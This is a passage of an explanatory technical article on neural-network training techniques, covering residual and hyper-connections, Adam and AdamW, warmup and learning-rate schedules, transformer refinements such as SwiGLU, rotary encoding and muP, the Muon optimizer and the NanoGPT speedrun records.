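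Deeper networks would have shown the benefit of residual connections, but few people could train such networks before 2015. He and colleagues wrote that year that better starting weights and normalization had largely solved the problem of getting networks with tens of layers to train at all, and that this exposed degradation, in which deeper networks do worse than shallower ones. They had seen an early sign of it at the start of 2015, when their own 30-layer ReLU network did worse than a 14-layer one. They published residual connections as the remedy by December, less than a year later. The LSTM and other networks had used related shortcut paths long before.

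Residual connections could have come before normalization, since De and Smith trained 1,000-layer networks without it by starting the residual branches at or near zero. But a researcher in 1995 would have needed a reason to try 50 layers and the computing power to do it.

### Hyper-connections and other successors

For almost ten years, most networks kept the 2015 formula. Later proposals replace its fixed weight of 1 with learned weights, or widen the main path. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, did both. Their networks carry several copies of the signal, called streams. With two streams h₁ and h₂, a layer F works as follows:

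- it reads a learned mixture: x = r₁h₁ + r₂h₂
- it updates the first stream: h₁ ← m₁₁h₁ + m₁₂h₂ + w₁F(x)
- it updates the second stream: h₂ ← m₂₁h₁ + m₂₂h₂ + w₂F(x)

An ordinary residual connection is the special case of this method with one stream and all weights equal to 1. The weights can be fixed after training or depend on the token. Using four streams adds about 394,000 parameters to a language model with 1.18 billion, an increase of 0.03 percent.

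In a 1-billion-parameter model, one stream with learned weights did slightly worse than the ordinary residual connection. Four streams lowered the validation loss from 2.811 to 2.781, and eight streams lowered it barely any further. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the loss fell from 2.581 to 2.559. The largest gain came in a model that uses 1.3 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. It trained 1.8 times faster and scored 47.8 percent instead of 41.8 percent on a set of science questions.

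The mixing weights bring back the problem that He's team demonstrated in 2016 by halving the main path. The matrices of m-values multiply from layer to layer, so the signal can grow or shrink without limit. Zhu and colleagues saw no instability in models of up to 7 billion parameters. But Xie, Wei and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 27-billion-parameter model (*mHC*, 2025), and its loss jumped after about 12,000 steps. The combined matrices amplified the signal by up to 3,000 times.

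The method keeps every m-value non-negative and makes each row and column of the matrix add up to 1. For example, a matrix with 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere turns streams with values 3 and 1 into 2.6 and 1.4, which still add up to 4. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so the total is preserved at any depth. The method obtains the matrix by making all entries positive and then rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The result is approximate, and the largest amplification was about 1.6. The table gives the scores of the 27-billion-parameter models in percent.

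| Test | Ordinary residual | Hyper-connections | Constrained version (mHC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

The constraint mainly makes training stable, since most of the improvement in scores came without it. In DeepSeek's optimised software, mHC added 6.7 percent to the training time. DeepSeek then used mHC in its released models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

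Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a different replacement in March 2026, called Attention Residuals. Each layer uses learned weights to choose among the outputs of earlier layers. Raschka, in *attention residuals*, describes the gains as consistent but modest, with an overhead of about 4 percent in training and 2 percent in use. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model uses the method.

Researchers don't yet agree on which part of hyper-connections matters. When Xie and colleagues added the components one at a time, mixing between streams accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 total reduction in loss. But *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that a simpler design without the mixing did about as well as mHC in models with 15 and 30 billion parameters. *GHC* (2026) splits each branch into parallel groups so that the branch can read from and write to the streams in more ways. It reports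 35 percent better training efficiency than the ordinary pre-norm residual connection in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

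## What do Adam, warmup and learning-rate schedules add to plain gradient descent?

Adam, warmup and learning-rate schedules change only the training steps, unlike normalization layers and residual connections, which change the network. Plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate for every weight throughout training, which wastes a lot of computation.

Suppose a loss has only two weights, x and y, and equals ½ × (20x² + y²), which is lowest when both are zero. Its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is 20 in the x direction and 1 in the y direction. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − 20η and y by 1 − η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tried two learning rates on a surface with these curvatures. At 0.09, each step multiplies x by −0.8 and y by 0.91, so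 both approach zero. At 0.11, each step multiplies x by −1.2, so x changes sign and moves further from zero each time, and the loss grows without limit.

Training on such a surface is stable only while the learning rate stays below 2 divided by the largest curvature, so the steep direction limits the rate for both weights. At a rate of 0.09, y needs about 24 steps to cover 90 percent of the distance to zero. If the curvatures were 20,000 and 1, the rate would have to be much lower, and y would need about 26,000 steps.

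### Building Adam from its parts

Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones. In the steep direction the gradients keep changing sign and mostly cancel, while in the flat direction they agree and add up. In its classic form, momentum adds 0.9 times the previous step to each new one, so a steady gradient ends up producing steps ten times as large. The largest curvature that training can tolerate also nearly doubles, from 2/η to 3.8/η. Adam keeps its average in this form, where g is the gradient:

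m ← 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g

The next part gives each weight its own step size, an idea that researchers had tried in several forms since the 1980s. Adam keeps a second, much slower average, this time of the squared gradient, and divides m by its square root:

v ← 0.999 × v + 0.001 × g²

If all of a weight's gradients were 100 times larger, m and √v would both be 100 times larger, and Adam's step would be the same.

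Both averages start at zero, so at first they are too small. After t steps, the weights inside the two averages add up to only 1 − 0.9ᵗ and 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Adam divides m and v by these numbers, a correction for the bias towards zero. The complete step is

w ← w − rate × corrected m / (√(corrected v) + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, by default 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested a default rate of 0.001.

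The table shows two weights over two steps at these settings. The first has gradients of 10 and then 6, and the second has gradients of 0.001 and then −0.0006.

| | Large gradient, step 1 | Large gradient, step 2 | Tiny gradient, step 1 | Tiny gradient, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 | 6 | 0.001 | −0.0006 |
| m | 1 | 1.5 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| v | 0.1 | 0.136 | 10⁻⁹ | 1.36 × 10⁻⁹ |
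| Corrected m | 10 | 7.89 | 0.001 | 0.00016 |
| √(corrected v) | 10 | 8.25 | 0.001 | 0.00082 |
| Decrease in the weight, Adam | 0.001 | 0.00096 | 0.001 | 0.00019 |
| Decrease in the weight, plain gradient descent | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.000001 | −0.0000006 |

Plain gradient descent moves the first weight 10,000 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by 0.001 on the first step. On the second step, the first weight's gradient has the same sign as before, so Adam moves it almost the full distance again. The second weight's gradient has changed sign, which cuts its step to a fifth of the previous one, but momentum still carries it in the old direction. The learning rate is roughly the furthest any weight can move in one step, which makes a sensible value easier to guess in advance.

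Without Adam's bias correction, the first step would be 3.2 times too large at the default settings. If the gradient stayed constant, the twelfth step would be 6.6 times too large, because m, the running average of the gradient, rises from zero much faster than v, the running average of its square. Kingma and Ba trained a small image-generating network with and without the correction. Without it, training became unstable when v averaged over a long period, especially in the first few epochs.

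Other tests in the Adam paper already suggested that Adam's advantage depends on the task. Adam beat SGD with momentum by a wide margin on movie reviews represented by which of 10,000 words they contained, but only marginally on CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10, v shrank almost to zero after a few epochs, so ε made up most of the denominator in Adam's update.

### AdamW and weight decay

Many training recipes use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step to discourage memorisation. One method multiplies each weight by a number just below 1. The other adds a penalty, ½λw², to the loss, which adds λw to the gradient. The two are equivalent in plain gradient descent once λ is rescaled by the learning rate. The common software libraries offered only the penalty.

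An L2 penalty and weight decay differ in Adam because Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √v along with the rest of the gradient, so the penalty hardly shrinks weights with large gradients. For two weights of 0.5 and λ = 0.01, the penalty adds 0.005 to each gradient. If √v is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, the penalty shrinks the second 100 times as much as the first.

In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) took the penalty on large weights out of the gradient and subtracted a fixed fraction of each weight separately, as in a 1988 description of weight decay. On CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with smaller images, their method, AdamW, reduced test error by about 15 percent (relative) compared with Adam with the penalty. This made it competitive with SGD with momentum on image tasks, where Adam had usually done worse.

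### Does Adam generalize worse than SGD?

In 2017, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues reported in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that adaptive methods, which use a separate step size for each parameter, do worse on new data than SGD, even when they fit the training data as well or better. On CIFAR-10, the best test error was 7.65 percent with SGD and 9.60 percent with the best adaptive method, RMSProp, a forerunner of Adam that lacks bias correction. The adaptive methods were ahead early in training and then stalled.

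Wilson and colleagues also built an example in which adaptive methods fail completely. Each training example has a label of +1 or −1 and these features:

- one feature equal to the label
- two features that are always 1
- some features that are 1 for this example and 0 for all others (one such feature if the label is +1, five if it is −1)

Only the feature equal to the label helps classify new data. If most labels are positive, the adaptive methods give all the weights the same size, with a positive sign for the first three features and the sign of the label for the unique ones. If that size is 1, a positive training example scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and a negative one scores −1 + 2 − 5 = −4, so the methods classify every training example correctly. A new example has none of the unique features seen in training, so it scores 3 if its label is positive and 1 if it is negative, and the methods label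 both positive. Gradient descent puts more weight on the useful feature, because every example pushes that weight the same way, and makes no mistakes.

The example proves that the two kinds of method can find different solutions, but not that they do so in real networks. Wilson and colleagues had tuned only the initial learning rate and its decay, leaving the other settings at their defaults. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with the original code and got the same ranking. When they also tuned the momentum and ε, all four methods they compared reached nearly identical test errors.

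Choi and colleagues had a mathematical reason to expect this. If ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is almost the same for every weight, and Adam turns into SGD with momentum. With enough tuning, Adam can therefore never do worse than SGD with momentum. The argument is sound, but it makes Adam look somewhat better than it is. The best values of ε in their experiments spanned ten orders of magnitude, and their best ImageNet result, 77.1 percent accuracy, came from a close variant of Adam with ε = 9,475. At that setting the division by √v has practically no effect, so the result is weak evidence that separate step sizes help.

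On a transformer language model, by contrast, Adam needed only 60 percent as many steps as SGD with momentum to reach a target error. The dispute over images was mostly about tuning, but tuning didn't explain Adam's advantage on text.

### Rare words and minibatch size

A few words make up much of any text, and thousands of rare words together make up much of the rest. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues argued in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) that SGD learns the rare words too slowly. In their simplified model, each word has its own weight and its own loss, and the total loss is the sum of these losses, each multiplied by its word's frequency π. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a weight's distance from its best value by 1 − ηπ.

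If the most common word makes up 10 percent of the text and a rare one 0.001 percent, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 10 fits the common word in one step, but it diverges at any rate above 20. At a rate of 10, the rare word has moved only about 10 percent of the way to its correct value after 1,000 steps. Adam's steps barely depend on the size of the gradient, so they barely depend on the word's frequency.

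The team then created the same imbalance in images. They started with MNIST, which has about 5,000 images of each of the ten digits, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each. They made the new images by putting a barcode in the corner of existing ones. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which made up half of the data, while Adam learned both the rare and the common classes. On the original MNIST, both methods drove the loss to zero. The experiment used all the data at every step, so random sampling of rare classes can't explain the difference. Kunstner and colleagues didn't claim that imbalance was the only reason for Adam's advantage.

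Later work found that SGD can match Adam when minibatches are small. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both methods. SGD with momentum matched Adam when each minibatch held 64 sequences of text, and fell behind as minibatches grew to 1,024. With a 1-billion-parameter model and minibatches of 16, SGD did better than Adam.

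With a fixed amount of text, a minibatch 16 times larger means a sixteenth of the steps. Adam makes up for this by making more progress per step, but SGD makes almost no more progress per step than it did with the smaller minibatch. The rare-word formula partly explains SGD's problem. In the example above, 16,000 steps instead of 1,000 would take the rare word 80 percent of the way instead of 10. The formula can't explain why SGD sometimes does better than Adam. Small minibatches are impractical for large models because developers train them on thousands of processors.

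Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, tested several explanations for the gap between Adam and SGD on text, images, DNA and molecules, and none held in every setting. On human DNA, SGD ended with a loss about 11 percent higher than Adam's, even though the data was split into five symbols with nearly equal frequencies. An image transformer trained on a large version of ImageNet ended with a loss about 12 percent lower with SGD than with Adam. In most settings, SGD did better below a certain minibatch size and Adam did better above it. That size was much larger for images than for text.

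The network's design also mattered. Zhang and colleagues started with a 50-layer residual network for images and replaced its parts one by one with newer ones, always using minibatches of 1,024. A positive figure means that SGD reached a lower training loss than Adam.

| Network | SGD's advantage |
|---|---|
| Residual network with batch normalization and ReLUs | +13.0% |
| Layer normalization instead of batch normalization | +7.3% |
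| Also GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU | −0.5% |
| Also convolutions that treat each channel separately | −11.9% |

In a small language model, using Adam only for the output layer and SGD for everything else closed 69 percent of the gap. This result fits the rare-word account, because the output layer has a separate set of weights for every token. It also fits the practice of developers who use Muon, a newer optimizer, and usually keep AdamW for the output layer, the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) and the normalization layers.

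These results may help explain why Adam arrived late. Neural networks in the 1990s mostly classified small images into a few equally common classes, where using a separate step size for each weight helps least. Researchers who tried it on such problems could easily have found little benefit.

### Why large steps fail at the start

Goyal and colleagues used large minibatches to cut the training time of a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet from 29 hours on 8 processors to one hour on 256. Each minibatch of 8,192 images replaced 32 minibatches of 256, so they also multiplied the learning rate by 32, from 0.1 to 3.2. If the gradient hardly changes over 32 small steps, one step 32 times as long ends up in nearly the same place. When they kept the rate at 0.1 with the larger minibatches, the error was 41.67 percent.

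That condition fails early in training, so the team tried three ways of starting:

| Minibatch | First five epochs | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | rate 0.1 | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | rate 3.2 at once | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | rate 0.1, then a jump to 3.2 | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | rate rising steadily from 0.1 to 3.2 | 23.74% |

Only raising the learning rate gradually matched the results of small-minibatch training. Starting with a low rate and then jumping to the full one was worse than no warmup, which is odd if the problem is confined to the first few steps.

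Experiments by Cohen and colleagues suggest why. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and tracked the largest curvature of the loss. When the learning rate was tiny, this curvature kept rising for almost all of training. At a rate of 0.01, it rose to 200, which is 2 divided by the learning rate, the point where steps become unstable. The weights then began to bounce back and forth along the steepest direction, wider each time, until the loss spiked. But the curvature stopped rising and hovered just above 200, and the loss kept falling, though unevenly. They named this state the edge of stability.

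Training can therefore correct itself when the curvature is slightly above the limit, but a sudden jump in the learning rate leaves the curvature far above it. At a rate of 0.1, the limit is 20, ignoring momentum. If the curvature has climbed to 20 when the rate jumps to 3.2, every step multiplies the distance from the valley floor by −63. If the rate instead rises evenly over five epochs, or about 780 steps, the first increase takes it to 0.104, and the factor is only −1.08. The bouncing then grows slowly, which gives the curvature time to fall. This account of warmup is an inference, since Cohen and colleagues used all the training data for every step. With minibatches, the curvature doesn't settle at a fixed value, although the learning rate still influences it strongly.

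Instability at high learning rates was also the main obstacle to large minibatches in other studies. According to *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017), AlexNet was hard to train with more than about 2,000 images per step because it diverged, while networks with batch normalization were much easier to train with large minibatches. *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (2017) describes warmup as a way to avoid divergence at the start. Even with warmup, Goyal and colleagues found that the error rose with minibatches above 8,192 images and that training diverged above 65,536.

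Transformers need warmup for further reasons. The 2017 transformer used this rule, where d is the width of the model, t is the step and the warmup lasts 4,000 steps:

rate = (1/√d) × min(1/√t, t/4000^1.5)

"Attention Is All You Need" raises the learning rate linearly for the first 4,000 steps, then lowers it in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number. For a model of width 512, the rate is 0.00000017 at step 1, 0.00017 at step 1,000, 0.0007 at step 4,000 and 0.00014 at step 100,000. One reason for the warmup is the model's post-norm design, since pre-norm transformers can train without it. Another is that Adam's first step moves every weight by about the full learning rate, even a weight whose gradient is tiny and mostly noise.

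### Why the rate comes down at the end

A minibatch gradient is the true gradient plus a random error, and the error doesn't disappear when the weights reach their best values. Take one weight, with curvature a and a random error of variance s². Let V be the variance of the weight around its best value. One step multiplies the existing variance by (1 − ηa)² and adds η²s². Once these two effects balance,

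V = η × s² / (a × (2 − ηa))

For small learning rates, the variance V is nearly proportional to the rate. If a and s are both 1, a rate of 0.1 takes 44 steps to cover 99 percent of the distance to the best value, but leaves the weight with a variance of 0.053. A rate of 0.01 takes 458 steps and leaves a variance of 0.005. Starting at the higher rate and finishing at the lower one keeps most of the speed and most of the accuracy.

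Kingma and Ba expected Adam to reduce its step size somewhat near the best value, because gradients there often change sign, which shrinks m compared with √v. In practice this isn't enough. Loshchilov and Hutter found that a learning-rate schedule substantially improved Adam's results on images. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with Adam at a constant rate, then continued training from several saved checkpoints while lowering the rate to zero. These continued runs consistently reached a lower loss than the constant-rate run.

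Lowering the learning rate also raises the limit on curvature. When Cohen and colleagues cut the rate from 0.01 to 0.0067, the curvature immediately started to rise again and stopped only near the new limit of 300. Smaller steps can therefore enter narrow valleys that larger steps would bounce out of.

Schedules differ in how fast they lower the learning rate, which the table gives as a share of its peak. Only the inverse square root row includes warmup, using the transformer's 4,000 steps in a run of 100,000.

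| Schedule | 25% of the run | 50% | 75% | 90% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step decay (divide by 10 at epochs 30, 60 and 80 of 90) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Cosine | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Linear | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Inverse square root | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| Constant, then linear over the last fifth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Goyal and colleagues used step decay, and Choi and colleagues used linear decay for all their comparisons. A constant rate followed by a short decay lets developers put off deciding how long to train. Loshchilov and Hutter compared a fixed rate, step decay and cosine decay on CIFAR-10, and cosine was clearly the best. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found negligible differences between the common schedules on small language models.

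Choosing the learning rate still takes trial and error. In *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent watched a single training run and rewrote the optimizer and its schedule along the way. On a small language model for Amharic, the standard recipe scored 83.48 bits per sentence (lower is better), and the agent improved this to 81.11. Trying several learning rates with the standard recipe gave 80.89. When the agent started from that tuned recipe, it reached 80.73, so most of the gain came from finding a good learning rate.

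## Which simple improvements to transformers have been found since 2019?

Developers have kept the transformer's overall design from 2017 but replaced most of its small parts, with changes that each take only a few lines of code. They moved normalization to the start of each block and swapped layer normalization for RMSNorm. They also adopted a different activation function, a different way of marking word order, new rules for the size of attention scores and learning rates, and an optimizer that competes with Adam.

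A transformer block has two parts. The first, attention, lets each token collect information from other tokens. The network multiplies a token's signal by three weight matrices to get three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value. The score that token i gives to token j is

score = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

where d is the length of the query and key lists. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and token i receives the average of the values, weighted by those shares. The other part, the feed-forward layer, works on each token separately. It widens the signal, usually fourfold, applies an activation function and narrows the signal again.

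### Gated activations and squared ReLU

The feed-forward layer of 2017 computes W₂ × max(0, W₁x). SwiGLU replaces the ReLU with a product:

output = W₂ × (swish(W₁x) ⊙ W₃x)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and swish(a) = a × sigmoid(a) is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. Each unit multiplies the swish of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum, so the first acts as a gate for the second. If the two sums are 2 and 3, the swish of 2 is 1.76 and the unit outputs 5.3. If the first sum is −4 instead, its swish is −0.07, so the gate is nearly shut and the unit outputs −0.2. The extra matrix W₃ would increase the layer's parameter count by half, so designers make the widened signal a third narrower to keep the count the same.

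Noam Shazeer, one of the designers of the original transformer, tested gated layers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). He trained models of equal size and measured their loss on new text:

| Feed-forward layer | Loss |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 |
| Swish without a gate | 1.683 |
| Product of two weighted sums, no activation function | 1.648 |
| ReLU as the gate | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 |

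Swish alone did no better than the ReLU, while a product with no activation function gave about 70 percent of the gain. The multiplication therefore probably matters more than the shape of the curve. A ReLU layer can only approximate the product of two features with straight pieces, but a gate computes it directly. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain.

Squared ReLU, max(0, a)², lets a network multiply two values without a third weight matrix, because uv = ¼ × ((u + v)² − (u − v)²). David So and colleagues found it in *Primer* (2021) with a program that made random changes to the transformer's code and kept the variants that learned fastest. The best variant combined squared ReLU with small convolutions in the attention layers. With 500 million parameters, it needed a quarter of the training computation to match an older Google design, but that reduction comes from all the changes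 together.

Researchers could have found both activations in 2017. Yann Dauphin and colleagues had published the gate for convolutional language models in December 2016, and the base transformer took only 12 hours to train on eight GPUs. But SwiGLU lowered Shazeer's loss by just 2.4 percent, and a team comparing translation scores from a few runs might well have missed a gain that small.

### Rotary position encoding

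Without extra information, attention ignores word order, because its scores depend only on what the tokens contain. The 2017 transformer added a fixed pattern of sine and cosine waves to each token's signal before the first block. *RoFormer* (2021), by Jianlin Su and colleagues, instead rotated the queries and keys inside every attention layer. The method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The angle per position differs from pair to pair.

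Suppose a pair turns by 30 degrees per position, and a query and a key start as identical arrows of length 1. At position 5 the query has turned by 150 degrees, and at position 3 the key has turned by 90. They are 60 degrees apart, so the pair contributes cos 60° = 0.5 to the dot product. At positions 105 and 103 the arrows are still 60 degrees apart, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens, not their absolute positions. The network can also learn to attend to the token two positions back by starting the key 60 degrees ahead of the query, so that the two line up exactly at that distance.

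The original evidence for rotary encoding was modest, with a BLEU score of 27.5 on English-to-German translation against 27.3 for the 2017 transformer. But the method adds no parameters and very little computation, and it suits language models, which process texts much longer than one sentence.

Vaswani and colleagues came very close to rotary position embeddings in 2017. They encoded position with sine and cosine waves because moving by a fixed distance then changes the encoding by a fixed linear operation, which is a rotation. But they added the encoding to the token embeddings instead of using it to rotate the queries and keys. The hardware of 2017 could have handled that rotation.

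### Normalized queries and keys

The dot product of a query and a key grows with the magnitudes of both vectors, and ordinary training doesn't limit those magnitudes. If a token can attend to only two others and their scores differ by 2, softmax gives them shares of 88 and 12 percent. If the scores differ by 20, the second share is about two billionths. The gradient that passes back through the softmax is proportional to the product of the two shares, which falls from about 0.1 to about 0.000000002, so the vanishing gradient problem occurs again inside a single layer.

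Query-key normalization rescales each query and key to a standard length before the dot product, which limits the size of the attention scores. According to Wang (2026), Nanochat, a small open project for training chat models, normalizes queries and keys after applying rotary position embeddings, then multiplies both by 1.2.

Alex Henry and colleagues introduced query-key normalization in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020), where it raised BLEU by an average of 0.93 on five translation datasets with little training text. Larger models later provided a stronger reason to use it. In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that image transformers with about 8 billion parameters diverged after a few thousand training steps as their attention scores grew, and that normalizing queries and keys prevented this.

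The division by √d in the 2017 formula shows that the transformer's designers worried about large attention scores. It corrects the scale of the scores when the weights are random at the start of training, but it doesn't adjust as the weights grow. Layer normalization was already a year old, so applying it to queries and keys would have been easy, but the problem this prevents was probably rare at the model sizes people trained in 2017.

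### Learning rates that carry over to larger models

Developers can test many learning rates on a small model but not on a large one, and the best rate for the small model is usually wrong for the large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, addressed this with maximal update parametrization (muP), a set of rules for adjusting training settings to the size of the model.

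With random starting weights, the contributions of a unit's n inputs partly cancel, so its total input grows only with √n. A training step pushes every weight in the direction that moves the total the same way, so the changes add up in proportion to n. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the width. With inputs of typical size 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, one step can change a unit's total input by about 0.26 in a layer of 256 units and by about 4 in a layer of 4,096, which is far too much when the total itself is about 1. To get the same effect at both widths, the learning rate has to fall in proportion to 1/n, here from 0.001 to about 0.00006.

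For Adam, the main muP rules are:

- The learning rate for matrices between hidden layers is proportional to 1/n.
- The output layer starts with weights proportional to 1/n instead of 1/√n.
- The learning rate for the embeddings stays the same at every width, because each token uses only one row of that table.
- Attention divides its scores by d instead of √d.

Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the resulting settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the original's published scores, and the tuning took 7 percent as much computation as training the larger model.

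Anyone who knew Adam could have done this calculation in 2017. Glorot and Bengio had applied similar reasoning to a network's starting weights in 2010, and muP extends it to how training changes those weights. Yang's group reached muP through a difficult theory of infinitely wide networks, and the shorter derivation came later. Researchers also needed muP less in 2017, when they could tune the 65-million-parameter base transformer directly.

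### A public contest in small changes

Most of these methods are used in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that Keller Jordan runs and documents in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024). Contestants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 processors as fast as possible until its loss on a fixed set of web text it wasn't trained on is 3.28 or lower. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 4 percent. Contestants may change almost anything except the training and test text, and they must submit enough runs to show that the result isn't luck. The starting point was Andrej Karpathy's 2024 replication of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The replication has 124 million parameters and took 45 minutes to reach the target.

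These are some of the records from the first nine months:

| Record | Date | Minutes | Main change | Speedup over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | June 2024 | 31.4 | Rotary encoding, tuned learning rate | 1.43 |
| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon | 1.26 |
| 5 | October 2024 | 15.2 | Squared ReLU, normalized queries and keys, some weights starting at zero | 1.47 |
| 7 | October 2024 | 12.0 | Newer version of the PyTorch software | 1.09 |
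| 9 | November 2024 | 8.2 | Extra shortcut paths, cap on output scores | 1.32 |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.0 | Attention within a sliding window, using new software | 1.43 |
| 21 | January 2025 | 2.9 | Smaller minibatches | 1.02 |

Several rows combine more than one change, and the gain from any change depends on what earlier contestants had already done, so these factors don't isolate the effect of each change. Initializing some weights to zero has the same purpose as muP's small output weights.

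### Muon

The contest's best-known product is Muon, an optimizer for weight matrices. It evens out how strongly a whole matrix changes in different directions, whereas Adam evens out how far individual weights move.

A gradient matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.02) scales inputs by different amounts in two perpendicular directions, by 2.01 along roughly (1, 1) and by 0.01 along roughly (1, −1). These two factors are its singular values. Adam's first step changes all four weights by the same amount, which reduces the smaller singular value to zero. Exact orthogonalization, which Muon approximates, sets both singular values to 1 and gives a step with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

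Each Muon step works as follows:

1. Update a running average of the gradient matrix, as in momentum.
2. Divide the result by its overall size to get a matrix X.
3. Repeat five times: X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged.
4. Subtract the learning rate times X from the weights.

The formula in step 3 keeps the directions and changes only their strengths. It turns a strength s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Starting from strengths of about 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the five rounds give:

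| Round | Strong direction | Medium direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The strengths never settle at exactly 1. Jordan and his collaborators found in experiments that a rough result, between about 0.7 and 1.1, was good enough, so they chose coefficients that enlarge weak directions as quickly as possible. Computing singular values the standard way would have made the optimizer too slow to be useful. The five rounds need only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do well even in low precision, and add less than 2 percent to training time. In the speedrun, Muon needed about two-thirds as much text as Adam.

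The iteration comes from a 1933 paper by Günther Schulz. David Carlson and colleagues proposed a related optimizer for neural networks in 2015, and Shampoo, another matrix-based optimizer, followed in 2018. In 2024, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed out that a simplified Shampoo amounts to orthogonalizing the gradient, and suggested using Schulz's iteration to do this with little computation. They sent Jordan a draft, and he tried variants in a similar contest on CIFAR-10 images. A team in 2017 could have combined the same parts, but it would have needed a reason to think that a crude approximation would be good enough. The contest provided that reason through quick, inexpensive trials.

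### Where the speedup came from

The research organisation METR examined all 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. METR sorted the records by the origin of the idea:

| Origin | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | Flash Attention 3, faster attention code | 6.7 times |
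| Adapted, with significant changes | Shortcut pattern from the U-net, an image network | 3.0 times |
| Invented in the contest | Muon | 1.6 times |

Measured on a logarithmic scale, since the factors multiply, imported ideas account for more than half of the total and invented ones for about a seventh. Muon's first record accounts for about half of the invented share. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention, compared with a third of those after January 2025. Contestants spent the early months applying published ideas and had to find new ones when those ran out.

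METR also rated how hard each idea was to see. Changes it rated shallow or moderate, such as adjusting a setting or moving to a new library, together gave about a 21-fold improvement. Deep ideas and breakthroughs multiplied that by about 1.5, which accounts for the full 31-fold improvement. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, made with the help of an AI model. The record contains only ideas that worked, so we can't tell from it how many people tried and failed.

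Over the first nine months, nearly all of the net speedup came from learning more per token. The text needed fell from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, nearly 14 times less, while the time fell 15-fold. The eight processors therefore handled about 3.7 million tokens a second at the start and 4.1 million at the end. Several records came from faster code, but other changes presumably offset most of that gain by making each token take longer to process.

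Improvements to the code mattered more later. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, by the contestant Larry Dial, gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 changes made in mid-2025. Ten changes to the model or its training saved about 19 seconds, and six engineering changes saved about 9. One engineering change depended closely on the hardware. The model had fewer than 100 single numbers that set the strength of various connections, and it trained more slowly with 56 or 72 of them than with 64, apparently because of how the processors read memory.

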